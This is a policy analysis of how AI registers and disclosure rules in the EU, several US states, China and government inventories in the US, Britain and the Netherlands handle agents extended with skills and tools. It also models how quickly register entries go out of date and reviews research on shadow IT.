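The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates most systems according to their purpose. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and border control. The Act also distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have one developed and put it on the market or into service under their own name, from deployers, who use a system in the course of their work.

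Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, sets out the current registration rules. Before an Annex III system goes on the market or into service, the provider must register itself and the system in an EU database. Public authorities also register their use, and may not use a high-risk system that is not in the database. Critical infrastructure systems go on national lists instead, and entries for policing and migration are closed to the public.

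The provider's entry has thirteen items, which the provider must keep up to date. They include contact details, a trade name, the intended purpose, a short description of the system's data and operating logic, and the instructions for use. None of the items requires the provider to name the base model or list the system's tools and skills.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended these rules with effect from 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The Commission had proposed to end registration for systems that have a listed purpose but that their providers judge not to be high-risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. The Parliament and Council kept the requirement, calling it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but shortened the form. Providers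 must still name the legal exception they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where the system is available. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

The amendment also delays the high-risk duties. Those for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The amendment postpones the rule that makes a system high-risk but not the article on registration, so providers seem to have nothing they must register until December 2027.

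### What the hiring skill would demand

The office assistant has no entry in the database, because general office help isn't on the list. Adding the hiring skill changes that, because under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent that screens CVs or ranks candidates is covered however its provider describes the technology. The company could hardly claim that its system is too minor to count, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and ranking applicants on their personal records almost certainly involves profiling. From December 2027, one page of instructions would therefore make the freight company a provider. The duties would fall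 on the company, though the manager may be the only person there who knows that the skill exists.

Before the assistant ranked anyone, the company would have to:

- set up a risk-management process that covers foreseeable misuse and continues for as long as the system is in use;
- test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance;
- write technical documentation, and arrange logging and human oversight;
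- run a quality management system;
- assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, sign a declaration that it does, keep the declaration for ten years and apply the EU's CE mark;
- register itself and the system in the database.

The company would also have a deployer's duties, because it uses the system. It would have to assign competent people to oversee the rankings, keep logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that an AI system is helping to make the decision. Smaller companies may use simplified documentation, and the 2026 amendments extended some of that relief. Even so, legislators wrote these duties with product makers in mind, rather than a company whose manager has written one page.

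A sensible manager who learned all this would probably drop the skill or buy a hiring product from a company that had already done the work, which could be good for applicants. But she has to learn it first, and nothing in the assistant shows her that the regulator has no interest in a page about customs forms, while a page about job applicants makes most of the Act apply.

The assistant's supplier may not have to help. When the freight company becomes the provider of this particular system, it replaces the supplier in that role. The supplier must then hand over documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, and since the amendments it risks a fine if it refuses. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. According to Nannini and colleagues, companies that sell general agent platforms can either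 exclude uses such as employment, by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest rules they can foresee. Exclusion is much cheaper. If the supplier has chosen it, the freight company has to document a system that it can't inspect, using little more than the information that developers of base models must give to anyone who builds on them.

If the manager had downloaded the skill instead of writing it, its author would usually have no obligations to her company either. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers of tools and components, but exempts people who publish these under a free and open-source licence.

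Two uncertainties remain in the hiring case. One is how lasting a change of purpose has to be. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the manager wrote no skill, but pasted fifty CVs into the assistant each month and asked for a ranking, she could say she had only used the product outside its instructions, although the effect on applicants would be the same. The skill makes the case against her company clearer, because the format requires a written description of what the skill does and when to use it.

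The other uncertainty is timing. Systems in service before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 regardless. On a plain reading, a company could keep using its hiring skill unregistered if it added the skill in November 2027, but not if it did so in January 2028.

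The security skill never has to be entered in the database. Annex III does not list security testing among its eight areas, and the Act mostly exempts openly licensed systems unless they are high-risk. The Commission may add uses only within those areas, so adding a new area would take new legislation. A new area would also cover companies that test their own defences, which are much more likely to register than criminals are.

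Legislators can ban a use of AI without any register. Since 2 December 2026, the same amendments have banned deployers from using an AI system to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, even if the provider intended the system for something else. The ban applies whether or not the deployer had to add a capability to the system. But enforcement depends on somebody finding the images, and a similar ban is harder to write for security testing, where attackers and defenders use the same skills.

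### When does a registered system become a different one?

Suppose the freight company complies and registers its hiring assistant. A month later, the manager connects a tool wrapper that looks up applicants on social networks. The company needs a new assessment only if this is a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change made after the system goes on the market or into service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose that the provider assessed.

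The purpose is still to rank applicants, but the change may affect compliance because the wrapper brings in personal data that the company has never tested for accuracy or bias. So the answer depends mostly on whether the first assessment foresaw a tool like this one. For hiring systems, the company decides that for itself. Among the purposes in Annex III, only biometric ones can currently require an outside inspection body. The company would have to tell that body about such a change, and the body would judge it.

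Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how well this definition suits agents. Nannini and colleagues think much of the variation in an agent's behaviour is legally harmless. An agent that chooses from a documented catalogue of tools, retrieves documents or learns within a conversation stays within its assessment, so long as the provider foresaw, tested and documented that behaviour. If an agent retrains itself on user data, that may count as a substantial modification. The hardest case is what they call emergent drift, in which an agent finds new ways to combine its tools or builds up memory over many sessions that gradually changes how it works.

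By this reasoning, the social-network wrapper is outside the catalogue and the company has to examine it. The reasoning also gives providers a motive to describe the catalogue very broadly at the start. A long list would not be enough on its own, because the provider must also have assessed the risks of what is on it. No regulator has yet ruled on how thorough that assessment must be. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The July amendments mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that inspection bodies use to describe their expertise, but do not define it there.

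Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) are more pessimistic in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that the whole Act rests on unstated assumptions: that one can draw a boundary around a system at deployment, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly between clearly defined roles. They consider these workable for conventional AI but brittle for agents.

Nannini and colleagues trace part of the problem to EU product law. The Commission's Blue Guide to that law has a three-part test for software changes. An updated product counts as new if the update alters its functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, the update changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then puts the result on the market or into service. All three conditions must hold. This works for a firmware update, which happens on a particular day,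 but drift has no specific date. The same installation may behave differently in March and in June although nobody has released anything.

This objection is strong for drift but much weaker for skills and tool wrappers. A skill has an author, a date and a text, so it is more like a firmware update than like drift. The definition can cover the wrapper for social networks. It works less well for twenty small additions over a year, if each is too minor to affect compliance but together they produce a system that nobody assessed.

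Drawing on the philosophy of artefacts, Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* that a system remains the same over time only if it keeps the same function, the same requirements for working properly, and the same level of performance against them. His example is a system that sorts emergency patients. During a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it on new hospital data in a series of overnight updates, and adds fairness constraints and a new type of explanation. Hospital engineers also make their own changes without the provider's oversight. The provider insists that it is still the same system, and its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians want a full reassessment. By Ferrario's criteria, the clinicians are right unless the provider had specified the changes in advance.

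That is a demanding standard, and if a regulator applied it to every addition, few agents would remain the same system for long. Ferrario's other point is more useful for registries: he argues that the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems running at the same time are the same one. In the example, twelve healthcare institutions have licences for the triage system. If each attaches different skills, it is unclear whether test results from one institution apply to the others, or whether one database entry can describe them all.

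Many changes that matter to users will not meet the definition. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, mention recalibration, changes to the interface and updates to other software on which a system depends. These can alter how far a doctor should rely on the output without requiring a new assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds above which a provider must tell the people affected, because notices of every change would overwhelm users. A public database that listed every addition to every high-risk system would have the same problem.

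### Keeping versions of an agent

A provider can't tell whether an agent has changed without a record of what it consisted of before. Nannini and colleagues therefore propose that providers save versioned snapshots of the running agent at set intervals, covering its tool catalogue, its memory and the policies that govern its actions. The provider would also continuously compare the agent's behaviour with the results of the original assessment. Drift beyond a set limit would automatically start a reassessment, and the provider would follow a written procedure to decide whether a change meets the legal definition.

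The simplest part of this would cost the freight company very little. Skills are text files, so ordinary software can compare this Monday's folder with last Monday's and show that somebody has added a page on job applicants. Such a record would also let an investigator see which skills the agent had on the day of an incident.

It is much harder to tell what the new page does. Comparing files shows that the text changed, but only tests can show whether the rankings became less accurate or less fair, and agents' results vary even when nothing has changed. Zhang and Long's audit showed that even SkillsBench, with three attempts per condition, could reliably detect only large losses on a single task. A small company that tested its hiring assistant a few times after each addition would miss most declines in accuracy or fairness. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no mature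 methods for evaluating agents of this kind.

They nevertheless conclude that providers cannot at present lawfully put a high-risk agent with untraceable drift on the EU market. They wrote this in April 2026, before the amendments postponed the high-risk requirements. For hiring systems, the conclusion can hold only from December 2027.

The proposal also leaves the records with the provider. An authority would see them if it asked, and the public database would change only if the provider decided that a modification was substantial. This fits the Act, which mostly has providers assess themselves, and it would let honest companies keep their entries correct. But it does nothing about companies that have never realised they are providers, and some companies that add a hiring skill are likely to be in that position.

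### Training computation as a trigger

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the base models that can do many kinds of task. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities are among the most advanced, and the law presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, which the Commission may accept or reject.

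Neither skill adds any training operations. If the office assistant runs on a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the developer has already notified the Commission, and adding the hiring skill does not make that notification any less correct. The openly released model, if trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, was below the notification threshold at release and stays below it however many security skills are added.

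The Commission has also issued guidelines on when a downstream developer who modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one. According to Nannini and colleagues, this happens if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. For the model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a modifier would have to use more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the amount at which a model is presumed dangerous. They report that critics find the one-third threshold both too broad and too narrow, and they note that the guidelines do not bind the courts.

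Judging by the evidence about additions, the more serious criticism of the rule is that it is too narrow. Toolformer, the small model that beat GPT-3 after learning to use tools, needed retraining equal to only about 0.1% of its original computation. A threshold of one third is more than 300 times higher, so the rule would miss this modification even though it was real retraining. In the rule's defence, thousands of companies make small adjustments to models, and a much lower threshold would classify them all as providers of general-purpose models.

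Under these rules, the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk regardless of computation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, in an annex to the Act, include the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office has confirmed that these factors can be decisive. So if researchers showed that common security skills made a modest open model dangerous, the Commission could in principle designate that model. But the person who wrote the skills would still not have to file anything. The resulting duties would fall on the model's developer, who may have had nothing to do with the skills and cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

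### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but creates no registry. It covers developers that train a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's own later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

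"Substantially modified" means something different in the California law than in the EU. The California law largely leaves the test to companies, because a large developer's framework must explain how it decides that a modification is big enough to report. A developer could choose to count new tools that it adds itself, but it has no duty to report what customers add. A customer who writes a skill has no duties under the law either, because they have not trained a frontier model. The law does not apply to the personnel manager or the owner of the security skill.

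The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This is fair to developers, but after a serious attack with the security skill, people could argue at length about whether the model or the skill had contributed the dangerous part. If the harm did count, and the open model was large enough to be a frontier model, its developer would have 15 days to report the incident to the state, though the developer might learn of the attack from the news.

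New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does include registration. The state has opened registration to large frontier developers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the revenue threshold is again $500 million. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Because the register lists only companies, it stays accurate when a customer writes a new skill, but New York can't learn about the skill from it.

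Illinois SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in a state law according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor might well ask how a developer tests its models with tools and skills attached, which would bring additions to the auditor's attention indirectly. The audits would not cover the freight company or the person with the security skill.

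These limits were deliberate. The laws address catastrophic risks from a handful of developers, and legislators set high thresholds so that ordinary businesses would have nothing to do. Other American rules apply to tools based on their use in hiring. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. But the three frontier laws don't show what AI systems in use can do, because they cover neither those systems nor most of the people who assemble them.

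### China's filings

China's rules apply to services offered to the public. Since March 2022, operators of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. The filing gives the operator's name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. If any of these details changes, the operator must report the change within ten working days. In 2023, new rules extended the filing duty to generative AI services with the same potential influence and added a security assessment. In practice, officials expect that assessment before a public launch, so this filing works much more like a licence.

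These rules do not cover the hiring skill while it is used only within the office. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, and a personnel department's assistant is not offered to the public. The security skill on a private computer is also outside the rules. A recruitment website that ranked applicants for thousands of employers would be different, because the algorithm rules expressly include ranking.

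If somebody turns either skill into a public product that calls a model already filed with China's regulator, the regulator has a local office register the application, which must display the model's name and filing number. This links the application to its base model, which the EU's form does not do. An investigator with complaints about several applications could see whether they shared a model.

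The duty to report changes could also cover some additions. If the operator of a public assistant adds a skill that takes it into a new line of business, the assistant's field of application has arguably changed, and the operator has ten working days to file. A skill that makes the assistant far better at something it already did would change none of the filed details, except perhaps the self-assessment. As in the EU, an addition is much more likely to fall under the law if it gives a system a new purpose than if it only makes the system more capable.

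## How accurate are the AI registers that governments already keep?

The EU's database and New York's register of developers are too new to have much of a track record. Governments have kept lists of their own AI for longer. These lists should be easier to keep accurate, because a government can order its departments to report and employs the people who fill in the forms. But governments rarely fine their own departments, so mistakes in these lists don't prove that companies facing penalties would do as badly.

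### The American inventories

In December 2020 President Trump ordered federal agencies to list the ways they use AI, and Congress later wrote the duty into law. Each entry describes a "use case", a particular purpose for which an agency uses or plans to use AI. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't take part.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked the inventories for 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counted about 1,200 uses at 20 agencies, about 200 of them in operation. Five agencies gave full information for every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. Some left out required facts such as the stage of development, and two listed systems that they later decided were not AI. GAO told all 15 to correct their lists. The Department of Homeland Security responded with its 2023 inventory, which GAO found also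 had gaps. GAO compared the entries with the instructions for filling them in, so its checks don't show how many uses went unreported.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counted 41 agencies taking part in the US federal AI inventory in 2025, up from 21 in 2023. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which collects the agencies' lists, published the combined inventory for 2025 on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

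It is hard to establish how fast the US federal list of AI uses grew in 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%, which implies about 2,100 uses the year before. The two outlets may have used different versions of the 2024 list.

A longer list doesn't always mean more AI, either. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425 in a year, but a NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much. NASA had started to include research and development, partly because the reporting requirements had changed. Anyone who used the 2024 list to estimate how much AI NASA had would have been wrong by a factor of more than twenty.

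FedScoop also describes faults in the entries. Some agencies don't maintain the identification numbers that let readers follow a use across years if its name changes. Many entries have no topic. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published less about how it manages risks than the year before.

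The label "high-impact" causes a different sort of error. Agencies had until early April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to uses with this label or stop those uses. Around that date, several agencies changed their inventories, in some cases adding detail and in others removing the label. Agencies also put 110 uses in a new category for uses that the rules presume are high-impact but that the agency has decided are not. Some of these decisions are probably right, but each agency labels its own uses and has to do extra work for those it labels high-impact.

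Agencies file once a year. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB encourages them to update their public lists between filings, and it expected some changes around the April deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency first published its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) on 10 February and has since updated it, with the current files dating from April and May. But if an agency exempts a use from a required safeguard, it must report that within 30 days. So government agencies can report events as they happen, at least when the event is a formal decision that a senior official has to sign.

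### What pressure achieved in Britain and the Netherlands

The British government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public records about algorithmic tools, in November 2021. It made the records compulsory for central departments and many of their associated public bodies in 2025. It promised that by the end of that year departments would publish a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that they met the deadline and counts 125 published records as of 2026.

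This is the clearest success of the three registers. The design of the promise probably helped, because departments had a finite list and a date, and anyone with the list could check whether a record was missing. The promise did not cover the associated public bodies, tools adopted after March 2025, or tools that departments had failed to identify. The article contains no independent audit of the records or figures on how often departments update them.

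No law requires the Dutch register, so it shows what political pressure alone can do. It opened in 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Open State (2024), a group that campaigns for open government, estimated that two years later the register held about 2% of the government algorithms that significantly affect people. That percentage depends on a guess at the total, because nobody had a full list.

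The Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had experimented with in the previous five years, and they named 433. Only 22 of these, or 5%, were in the government's register, according to the court's report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024).

The 5% figure makes the register look worse than it was, because most of the 433 systems were experiments or had already been dropped, and many did not have to be registered. The organisations were using 120 systems. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those, the register would have covered only 18% of the AI in use. The true share may have been lower, because the court relied on what the organisations told it and excluded AI that civil servants used on their own initiative.

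Parliament then passed several motions demanding more entries. The interior ministry told parliament in a letter that the register had grown from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 that September (Ministerie van BZK, 2025). In 2025, ministries registered 160 algorithms with direct legal effects on citizens, up from 89 in 2024, and eight high-risk AI systems, up from four. The interior ministry's *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025* reports that every ministry had finished registering its high-risk systems. These figures count new entries and don't show how many old ones have been corrected.

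Whether a ministry has "finished" also depends on which algorithms it calls high-risk. The Algemene Rekenkamer warned that organisations have an incentive to avoid that label, because it brings the strict requirements of the EU's AI Act. Work on other algorithms was slower. By mid-2025 the tax authority had identified 84 with direct legal effects and dealt with 39, according to the Ministerie van Financiën (finance ministry). National bodies have until the end of 2026 to register the algorithms they use to select people for checks. They may leave out details that would help fraudsters, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026).

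Users have complained about the quality of the entries throughout. When the Ministerie van BZK surveyed the register's users, they asked for fewer empty and badly completed fields, among other things. In October 2026 a trade publication for local government still reported incomplete entries and called algorithms bought from suppliers a blind spot (Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026)). The ministry has asked the government's internal auditors to examine the register's quality and completeness. It decided in 2025 that a legal duty to register was not yet appropriate.

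A legal duty might not have fixed the poor quality of the entries. Australia has required most national agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers found many of the statements hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). Pressure from a law or parliament seems to get entries published, but it has done less to make them informative, perhaps because officials find it easier to count entries than to judge them.

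### Do the entries mention skills or tools?

On the American form, agencies give the supplier's name, the problem the AI should solve, its expected benefits and its outputs. They also describe the data used to train or evaluate it, and say whether the project includes custom-written code. The form has no field for the base model, prompts, skills or connected tools. An agency that connected its chatbot to a payments system might have to change its description of the outputs. If it only added a page of instructions on handling complaints, it could file the same answers as the year before.

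General assistants, which are the easiest systems to extend, get the least detail. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, writing code and searching the agency's own information. This is sensible, because nobody could write a separate entry for every office that uses a commercial product. But more than three quarters of the large agencies told OMB they had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Any of those employees who can add instructions can put the assistant to a new use, and the inventory will still have one line for the whole agency.

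A new job can require a separate entry if it is high-impact. Suppose the personnel office of a federal agency adds the freight company's hiring skill to its assistant. A use is high-impact only if the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision, so the office could argue that its use doesn't qualify because a human makes the choice after reading the ranking. Many agencies gave a similar reason for the 110 uses they reclassified, according to Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory. She told FedScoop the definition was "extremely narrow".

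The British and Dutch definitions are more promising on paper. The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines a tool as a product, application or device that helps to solve a specific problem with complex algorithms. A department might reasonably treat an assistant with a hiring skill as a new tool, because it now solves a different problem. The Dutch ministries define an algorithm as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question, which comes close to describing a skill. In practice, both registers list whole tools or algorithms, and a team that adds a skill to one would have to recognise that it had made something new.

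### How quickly an entry goes out of date

Suppose an agency files an accurate entry. Material changes to the system then occur at random, at an average rate of r per month, and nobody reports them. The first change makes the entry wrong, and it stays wrong until the agency renews it T months after filing and corrects every error.

If changes are independent of each other, the chance that none has happened t months after filing is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the whole period between renewals gives the share of entries that are accurate at a typical moment:

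share accurate = (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)

With yearly renewal, the share is about 58% at one change every ten months (rT = 1.2) and about 8% at one change a month (rT = 12). Both rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often officials extend their AI systems. The table shows the results under other filing rules at the same two rates.

| Filing rule | One change every ten months | One change a month |
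|---|---|---|
| Yearly renewal, no changes reported | 58% | 8% |
| Yearly renewal, half of changes reported | 75% | 17% |
| The same, but each report corrects the whole entry | 79% | 54% |
| Renewal every three months, no changes reported | 86% | 32% |
| Renewal every month, no changes reported | 95% | 63% |

If a system changes once a month and half the changes are reported, an average of six a year still go unreported. A single unreported change is enough to make an entry wrong, so five entries in six are wrong. Requiring whoever reports a change to check the rest of the entry too would help far more, because the entry would then be accurate whenever the latest change was reported, even if earlier ones were missed. Checking would take little work for a system with a short description and rather more for an agent with forty skills.

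The model overstates the accuracy of real registers because it assumes that every entry is correct on the day of filing. That was not true of 15 of the 20 inventories that GAO checked. If only 70% of entries start out accurate, the 58% figure falls to about 41%. Systems with no entry reduce coverage further.

In another respect it may be too pessimistic, since it assumes every system changes at the same rate. If half the systems never change and the other half change twice a month, the average is still one change a month, but 52% of the entries are accurate instead of 8%. The higher figure is less reassuring than it seems, because the wrong entries all belong to the systems that people keep extending.

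The rate also depends on which fact an official needs. If a system changes supplier once in five years, yearly renewal keeps the supplier's name accurate about 91% of the time, even if the description of the system's capabilities is nearly always out of date. The American inventory may therefore already be good enough for finding the responsible party. An official who relied on it for current capabilities would need much more frequent updates and a form with a field for recording them.

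### What people have done with incomplete lists

Wirtschafter's analysis shows that even an incomplete inventory can expose a problem. The rules require safeguards for high-impact uses, and the entries revealed that many agencies were avoiding them with the same argument, that AI was not the principal basis for a decision. This weakness in the definition would have been hard to see from any single agency's files. Friedler suggested the clearer test of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. OMB would still have to change the definition to fix the problem.

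*SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration told the agency it needed a board to govern AI and better classifications for its high-impact uses. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025) used the Dutch national register, among other sources, to examine whether the country's ten largest municipalities follow privacy law when they use algorithms.

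Lists like these can also inform public debate about uses that an agency might not have advertised. FedScoop found entries for two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, part of the US health department, that look for grants and job descriptions conflicting with the president's orders against diversity programmes.

A reader may take a partial register for a complete one. An official who used NASA's 2024 inventory to decide where to send auditors, for example, would have missed hundreds of projects. The risk is smaller when an outside auditor publishes an estimate of what is missing, as the Algemene Rekenkamer did with its figure of 22 out of 433. Where registration is compulsory, a missing entry also shows that a department has broken a rule, so a journalist or auditor who finds an omission can ask why without first proving that the system did harm. That doesn't work for a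 skill that an official has added to a registered chatbot, because current American rules may not require the agency to report it.

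## What does research on shadow IT say about unreported tools?

A clerk who writes a skill without telling anyone is creating what researchers call shadow IT, which office workers were doing long before language models existed. *Shadow IT* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2017) defines it as hardware, software or services that people build, introduce or use for their jobs without their organisation's explicit approval, or even its knowledge. An employer has better means of finding unreported tools than most registrars have, because it owns the computers, writes the rules and can dismiss people who break them.

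In the 1980s and 1990s, shadow IT was typically a spreadsheet or small database that someone in accounts had built because the official system could not do the job. Later, employees installed their own programs. In *Shadow IT*, Silic and Back (2014) analysed an organisation's database of unapproved software and found mostly content applications, utility tools and "greynet" programs, which users install to communicate over a network. Cloud services then made installation unnecessary, and since 2022 employees have brought in chatbots and agents.

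Haag and Eckhardt also count unapproved changes to approved software as shadow IT. Their example is an Excel macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet that automates repetitive work. This is the closest precedent for a skill, because the company has approved Excel but doesn't know about the macro.

In *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019) use "shadow IT" only for tools that a department hides from the IT department or never mentions to it. They call a tool that the department runs openly "business-managed IT", so the same tool can stop being shadow IT without any change to the tool itself.

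### Causes, benefits and harms

Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 studies of shadow IT published between 2000 and 2018. The two most common explanations, each in 41% of the studies, were that the IT department and the rest of the business did not understand each other, and that official systems had shortcomings. Slow IT departments and easy access to technology each appeared in 21%. These percentages show what researchers wrote about, which may differ from what drives employees. Case studies and interviews dominate the field, and only five of the studies used experiments.

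van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, asked employees directly. They interviewed 32 people at a large professional services firm in the Netherlands. Ten said they had needed a function that the approved tools lacked, eight mentioned habit, and four said a client's project required the software. The freight company's clerk would fit the largest group, since no approved product contains the company's own customs procedure.

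This literature suggests that shadow IT has real benefits. A third of the studies in the review mention higher productivity and a quarter mention innovation. In one case, employees built a web platform that combined construction drawings, scheduling and price calculations for sales staff and engineers. The review also cites research in which people performed better with tools they had made themselves than with tools made by others.

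Security and privacy problems are the harms mentioned most often, again in a third of the studies, followed by inconsistent data and duplicated work. In one study that Klotz and colleagues cite, all ten IT managers mentioned security threats, but only four of the ten business managers were concerned about them.

Another harm is that departments often come to depend on the one or two employees who built and maintain a shadow system without documenting it. If the clerk leaves the freight company, the assistant will keep following the page of customs instructions after the rules change, and perhaps nobody will remember that the page exists.

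### How common is it?

The most commonly repeated figure is that 80% of employees use unapproved software. Haag and Eckhardt give it, and so do Klotz and colleagues, but both cite the same trade article. The number may go back to a survey by the market researchers Stratecast and Frost & Sullivan, which Out-Law's *Some businesses unprepared for 'shadow IT' use, according to survey* describes. The survey covered 300 IT staff and 300 other employees at companies with at least 1,000 people in Britain, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Among the IT staff, 83% had used at least one cloud application without approval, compared with 81% of the others. These percentages don't measure how heavily people used the applications, which could range from sending one file to running a department.

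Other common claims are just as poorly supported. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, write that a systematic review concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate shadow IT. Klotz and colleagues, who wrote that review, took the statement from a news article rather than from their 107 studies. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a later review of 67 studies, puts adoption at 41% in 2022 and possibly 75% by 2027. The same two numbers appear in a forecast by the consultancy Gartner about employees who acquire, modify or create technology that their IT departments can't see.

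The survey at the Dutch firm was smaller, but what it measured is much clearer. Van Acken and colleagues invited about 2,000 employees and analysed 450 complete answers. They asked separately about client projects, general work and personal use, and about four kinds of shadow IT. Almost two thirds of respondents had installed their own applications for client projects, and about a fifth had used tools they had built, such as a spreadsheet, a forecasting model or a small program. The need for home-made tools did not differ significantly between departments or ranks.

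That fifth is probably the best available guide to how common private skills might become, but it comes from one firm where most staff have university degrees, and only a minority chose to answer. Building a forecasting model also takes more effort than writing a page of instructions, so the share of people who write skills could be higher.

These surveys count people who have ever used an unapproved tool. To predict how quickly entries go out of date, a registrar would need to know how many tools each person added in a month and whether any of them changed what an approved system could do, which none of the surveys measured.

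### What reduces it, or brings it into view?

Haag and Eckhardt expect bans on shadow IT, the most obvious response for managers, to backfire. Someone who adopted a tool because the official system was an obstacle faces a larger obstacle once the company blocks the tool, and may keep using it in secret. Haag and Eckhardt presented this as a hypothesis and asked other researchers to test it. Klotz and colleagues also advise against complete bans, except perhaps for critical processes and heavily regulated businesses, but their evidence was mostly interviews and case studies.

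An employee at the Dutch firm said that when a website is blocked on the work laptop, people open it on a phone instead. Others use a laptop that the client provides, which some interviewees saw as a way to move the risk to the client. In both cases the employer can no longer see the tool, although the same person is using it for the same work. An AI registry could also push use out of view if companies responded to it by running extended agents on a supplier's or customer's account.

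Monitoring finds some unreported tools. Klotz and colleagues list methods such as scanning computers for installed software, reading help desk requests and surveying staff. The Dutch firm compares the software on its computers with a blocklist and emails people who break the rules. But its policy allows some outside tools for private purposes, and the monitoring can't distinguish private use from work. Similarly, if a company allowed an AI assistant for writing letters but not for ranking applicants, a list of installed programs wouldn't show which task staff used it for.

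The evidence that training would help is mixed. One study cited in the review found that 80% of employees who broke IT standards did not know they were breaking them, which suggests that telling them would help. But people at the Dutch firm used unapproved tools even though they could describe the dangers of data leaks and malware, and two of them noticed the contradiction during the interview.

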